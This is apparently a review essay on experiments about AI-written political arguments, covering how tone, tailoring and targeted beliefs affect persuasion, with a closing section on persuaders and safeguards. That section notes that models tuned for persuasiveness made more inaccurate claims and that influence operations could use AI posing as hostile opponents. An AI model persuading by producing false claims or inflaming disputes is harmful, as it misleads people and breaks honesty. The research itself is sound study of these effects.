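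That is a fair reading, but a person who has just been called absurd may also be angry, and angry people may say they are ready for sacrifices that they would not consider an hour later. Their opinion about college fees may not have changed. The results of Experiment 5 fit this interpretation quite well, since anger could plausibly make people more defiant without making them feel better prepared for a live interview. The results of Experiment 4 fit it less well, because confidence rose too. Neither experiment measured anger, so we can't tell how much of the effect it explains.

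Demsas raised a similar worry, that people might insist in the moment that they hold a belief even more strongly and then think it over later. Velez replied that participants in persuasion studies generally do not seem to be trolling or trying to please the researcher, because different political groups respond so similarly. That similarity is some evidence against dishonest answers, but sincere, brief anger would also look similar across groups.

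A follow-up survey would help distinguish a real change of attitude from irritation, since a real change should last longer. Velez told Demsas that he and Liu had not run one for the hostile arguments. Velez guessed that the effects might last longer than those of blander texts because people remember heated exchanges. Velez and Liu did check whether the hostile text had driven participants to quit the survey, which could have distorted the comparison. Few dropped out, and the losses did not appear to affect the results.

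Velez and Liu suggest that tone might matter because of a tit-for-tat process, in which people tend to answer in the style others use with them. Respectful arguments therefore get a respectful hearing, while aggressive ones provoke aggressive responses, and the conflict escalates until both sides are more entrenched. They see their results as the mirror image of Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's finding that conversations in which people exchange personal stories without judgment can reduce hostility towards disliked groups.

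Under motivated reasoning, people harden an attitude because they care about it, whereas in a tit-for-tat exchange they retaliate against rudeness and might do so even over an issue that means little to them. Testing hostile arguments on peripheral issues would therefore help to tell these explanations apart.

Experiments 4 and 5 provide no direct evidence for either. Participants no longer wrote down their thoughts about what they read, so there is no record of whether they responded with hostility of their own. It is also not obvious whom they would have been retaliating against. Velez says the consent form warned them that they might be interacting with an AI system, but the argument itself appeared as an ordinary block of text in a survey.

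### How the conclusion changed

Velez and Liu posted the first version of their preprint in January 2023. Its abstract reported no evidence of polarization and mentioned no exception for hostile arguments. The version they posted on 22 March did the same for "three studies", and the American Political Science Review received the manuscript that day. Velez and Liu collected the data for Experiments 4 and 5 in October and returned a revised manuscript in early December, which the journal accepted in May 2024. The published abstract reports "credible evidence of attitude polarization, but only when arguments are contentious and vitriolic".

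The reviewers proposed the missing condition, and Velez and Liu preregistered each new experiment and repeated the first of them within a fortnight, so the change does not look like a search for a more exciting result. However, anyone who cites the preprint as evidence that arguments never backfire on core issues is citing a conclusion that Velez and Liu have since narrowed.

Velez and Liu now present their five experiments as reproducing the pattern of the wider dispute. Studies that used fact-checks and newspaper-style arguments found that people moved towards the information, while Taber and Lodge, who used more heated material, found polarization. This difference in tone may partly explain the conflicting results, though Taber and Lodge took their arguments from interest groups addressing the general public, and those differ considerably from a paragraph that insults one reader's opinion.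 Velez and Liu also warn against concluding that the result vindicates motivated reasoning, because polarization appeared only under narrow conditions. Velez later called it a "corner case" in *The Fairest Test*.

Some accounts omit these qualifications. Jack Wippell, a doctoral student who summarized the article for the American Political Science Association, writes that the last two experiments detected "clear evidence of polarization", but does not mention that the defense result failed to replicate. The introduction to the Atlantic interview says that backfire appears "when the fact-check is rude". But the experiments concerned opinions, and no participant read a correction of a false belief.

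## Later experiments on tone and tailoring in AI persuasion

Velez and Liu designed their experiments to test a theory of political opinion, so they left out comparisons that a study of AI persuasion would need. The model wrote a new counterargument for each participant, but no comparison group read a standard argument on the same issue. The experiments therefore can't show whether tailoring made the arguments more persuasive. Participants also gave their final answers within minutes, and they read a fixed text, without the chance to object or ask for evidence that a chatbot would give them. Later experiments fill some of these gaps, and two of them examine tone again.

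### Rude replies with the same reasons

In Experiment 5, the hostile and civil arguments differed in their reasons as well as their tone. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) separated the two. In July and August 2023, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen asked 3,303 party supporters in the United States and Britain to imagine posting on social media about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from an invented user who disagreed.

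Each reply had four parts of a sentence or two, and chance decided the version of each part:

- The tone was either respectful or mocking, with phrases such as "Oh brilliant!" or "Utter nonsense".
- The writer claimed to support the participant's party, the opposing party or neither.
- The writer either cited evidence or only expressed a feeling such as anger or sadness, without giving an argument.
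- The writer was either open to compromise or thought it unlikely.

GPT-4 wrote each part from a separate prompt, and the software joined the parts. A piece of evidence was therefore as likely to follow a mocking opening as a respectful one.

Participants wrote an answer to the reply, and three coders graded it. A high-quality answer gave a properly reasoned justification or offered to compromise, and contained no disrespect or partisan attack. Respect in the reply raised the share of such answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. When the reply had all the favourable features, including no mention of a party, the estimated share rose from 24% to 47%. Evidence and respect also made participants more willing to accept that people could have valid reasons for disagreeing.

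Participants' agreement with their own view and their certainty about it did not differ detectably between any versions of the reply. About 3,200 people answered these questions, which gave the experiment a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between mocking and respectful replies. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how differently people felt about the two main parties and how extreme they were on ten general issues. Tone affected neither score. Both were slightly lower after a reply from a supporter of the participant's own party, but the evidence weakens after correcting for the number of tests.

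Velez and Liu proposed a tit-for-tat explanation for polarization under hostile arguments. In these results, participants answered mockery with disrespect, as the explanation predicts, but did not become more attached to their positions.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because they measured different things. Hostile arguments hardened views most reliably on Velez and Liu's extremity scale, and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues did not ask about sacrifices. They did try to leave room at the top of the agreement scale by having GPT-4 restate each position in very strong terms such as "must" or "in all circumstances". The mockery in their study was also milder, taking up a sentence or two of a longer reply, whereas Velez and Liu's participants read a full paragraph of condemnation.

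The experiment also had no control group that read no counterargument, so it could not detect whether mocking and respectful replies had softened or hardened people's views by the same amount. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that a reply citing evidence moved people no further than one that only expressed feelings. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that participants resisted because they had chosen issues they felt strongly about. But participants in Velez and Liu's Experiment 3 had also chosen their issues, and a full paragraph of civil argument still moved them. The replies in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment may have contained too little argument to persuade anyone.

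### Chatbots that argue back

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested tone in live conversation and included the missing control group. They ran two experiments in January and February 2025 with 1,035 Americans in total. Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then discussed the issue they held the most extreme view on with a chatbot running GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and had to send it at least six messages.

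One version of the chatbot argued bluntly against participants, without the hedges and acknowledgements that signal openness. Another acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions while making its counterarguments. The first experiment also had a version that acknowledged the participant's view but asked no questions. The control group chatted about firefighters.

Hruschka and Appel measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale, giving scores from 0 to 5. Across the two experiments combined, the blunt chatbot moderated views by 0.28 standard deviations more than the firefighter chat, and the chatbot that listened by 0.27 more. This finding depends on pooling the experiments, because the differences between groups in the first alone were too small to distinguish from chance. With the control groups included, average extremity fell by 0.55 and 0.63 points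 in the two experiments. Some of that fall is probably the usual drift of extreme scores back toward the average, which also complicated Velez and Liu's Experiment 2.

The chatbot's manner had a much larger effect on feelings about other people. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue. Those who talked with the listening chatbot felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer than the control group and 0.55 warmer than those who talked with the blunt one. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them like their opponents less. It was not abusive, so the experiment doesn't show what effect insults would have in a conversation.

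The chat window labelled the chatbot as an AI throughout, whereas Velez and Liu revealed the source of their arguments only at the end. People moderated their views anyway, and in the second experiment their general attitude to AI made no detectable difference.

Two other studies followed participants for longer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* covers conversations between GPT-4 and 1,968 people about topics such as housing and immigration. When GPT-4 was instructed to weaken a participant's view, confidence in that view fell, and the drop was still detectable up to 21 days later. When it was instructed to strengthen the view, confidence did not rise. A ceiling effect could explain some of this difference, as it could in Velez and Liu's early experiments. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot made people's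 views less polarized, and the effect remained significant after a month.

The main exception among the conversational studies is *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, in which some people's views hardened after they talked with a chatbot whose values opposed theirs. It had 336 participants and covered a single topic, US defence spending, so it is weaker evidence than the larger experiments.

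### Which belief the argument attacks

Fact-checkers reliably change what people believe, but the opinions those beliefs seem to support often stay put. Liu, Velez and the political scientist Scott Clifford offer an explanation in *Beyond Belief Change*, which the American Political Science Review has accepted. Most beliefs about an issue, they argue, do little to hold up a person's opinion on it. As a rough model,

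change in opinion = w × change in belief,

where w is the weight of that belief in the person's opinion. If a correction lowers a belief by 20 points on a 100-point scale, a person with a w of 0.5 shifts by 10 points and one with a w of 0.05 shifts by a single point.

To test this, Liu, Velez and Clifford used conversations with a language model to identify an opinion each participant held deeply and the belief the participant described as central to it, which they call the focal belief. A distal belief is relevant to the opinion, but the participant did not mention it. For example, if someone supports stricter gun laws because they believe such laws prevent suicides, that belief is focal, and an unmentioned belief about the laws' effect on burglaries is distal. Participants then read an AI-written counterargument to their focal belief, one to a distal belief, or a placebo text. The researchers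 ran the experiment on two large online samples and questioned participants again later.

Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they attacked. The effect persisted after ten days according to the abstract on Liu's website, or after one week according to the preprint, *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025). Counterarguments to focal beliefs changed opinions more, and for longer, than counterarguments to distal ones.

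This is the closest test so far of what tailoring adds to a counterargument. Both groups read AI-written arguments on an issue they cared about, but only one group's arguments attacked the reason they had given. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants were just being agreeable briefly. The study had no hostile condition, so we still don't know whether an insulting attack on someone's central reason would provoke them more than one on a minor reason.

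### Issues, beliefs and traits

Findings on personalized persuasion seem to conflict, partly because "personalized" can mean several procedures. Velez writes in *The Fairest Test* that a tailored experiment may start from "a belief they hold, a concern they have, their identity". A persuader can target the issue a person cares about or the belief that supports the person's view, or adapt the message to traits such as age, party or personality.

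The largest reported gain has come from matching the message to issues the listener cares about. In the working paper *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, Liu and Velez had a language model write audio ads for candidates in a hypothetical election. They matched some ads to the listener's demographics, some to personality and some to the issues the listener had named as priorities, and compared them with an ad about affordability, one of the best-performing messages of the 2024 US election. Ads on the listener's priorities raised support for the candidate by over 10 percentage points more than the affordability ad did, about a quarter of the effect of belonging to the same party. Matching by demographics or personality had mixed effects.

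A gap that large is plausible because people's priorities vary so much that even an excellent ad about prices leaves out most voters' main concern. But unlike counterarguments, the ads presumably promise listeners something they already want, so a voter can switch to a candidate without changing any opinion. The 10 points therefore don't indicate how far a tailored argument would move someone who disagrees with it.

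Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from personalization when the issue was held constant. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, they tried four kinds of AI-written persuasion against people's existing views. All four shifted opinions, but tailoring the message to the reader's traits and beliefs and making the exchange interactive each added little to the effect of a single generic message.

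Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalizing the messages and using larger models had smaller effects.

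Some evidence seems to favour adapting messages to people's traits. MIT News (2023) reported that political ads matched to one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the single best ad for everyone. Matching on more attributes added nothing. Party may be useful because it predicts what somebody already believes, in which case matching on party would be a crude way of choosing which belief to address.

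*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a debate experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the pairs where the AI and human were not equally persuasive. Because this figure compares a personalized AI with human debaters, it doesn't separate the effect of the demographic information from the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human.

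Sorting the studies this way resolves much of the conflict, but Argyle and colleagues are an awkward case, because their customization included beliefs. The focal-belief result suggests one reason why the gain could be small. Let F be the average effect of attacking the belief that a person's opinion depends on, and D the effect of attacking another relevant belief. A generic argument happens to attack the right belief for some share of people, p, so its average effect is pF + (1 − p)D. Choosing the right belief for everyone adds

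F − [pF + (1 − p)D] = (1 − p)(F − D).

Suppose F is 0.30 standard deviations and D is 0.10. If a good generic argument already attacks the main reason of 80% of readers, tailoring adds 0.04, which is too small to detect in most experiments. If it attacks the main reason of only 20%, tailoring adds 0.16. On this account, choosing which belief to attack is worthwhile when people hold the same position for many different reasons, but adds very little when they share one. The calculation assumes that the tailored argument is as well made as the generic one, which may not hold when a model writes it in seconds and researchers have tested the generic one in advance.

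No experiment has yet varied all three kinds of tailoring and measured their effects on the same outcome. Until one does, researchers can only rank them roughly, by comparing 10 points of candidate support with a fraction of a standard deviation in opinion.

### Consequences for persuaders and safeguards

Most of these experiments used older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o-mini, and much stronger ones now exist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive on social and political issues than experienced human persuaders, including the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The effect sizes of the older studies are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive current systems can be. The comparisons between methods may still hold, since a stronger model should be better both at finding a person's main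 reason and at writing a good generic argument.

The practical advice for persuaders is to find out what people care about and why, which a chatbot can do by asking. Demographic data and personality profiles seem to add little to people's answers. Persuaders also have little reason to be rude. In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, mockery did not detectably harden people's positions, but it made the writer seem less well informed and the argument seem weaker.

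Someone who wants to inflame a dispute has different incentives. Hostile text made Velez and Liu's participants slightly more willing to suffer for their positions, and Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot seems to have made people colder towards their opponents. Covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Such an operation could pose as a rude member of the other side.

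AI-written corrections face the problem that *Beyond Belief Change* describes. They may fix a false belief without changing the opinion, because the opinion never depended on that belief. Asking first which belief matters should help. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues let people pick the claim. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory and had each of them discuss it with a model instructed to debunk it. Belief fell, even though these theories often have deep ties to religious and ethnic identity.

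The same techniques work for false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made in conversation and found that the training and prompting methods that increased persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. The models persuaded largely by producing a lot of information quickly. Anyone who tunes a chatbot to correct errors as persuasively as possible therefore risks adding new ones and would need to check its accuracy separately.

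This evidence weighs against two obvious safeguards. Limits on personal data would restrict tailoring by traits, which seems to be the least effective kind, but people tell chatbots their concerns and reasons voluntarily. Filters against abusive language would block much of the text that hardened views in Velez and Liu's experiments but let through the polite arguments that changed people's views. Testing how persuasive and accurate a model is, and retesting it after any extra training, would address the sources of influence that Hackenburg and colleagues found to matter most. This would be harder to enforce for models that anyone can download and retrain.
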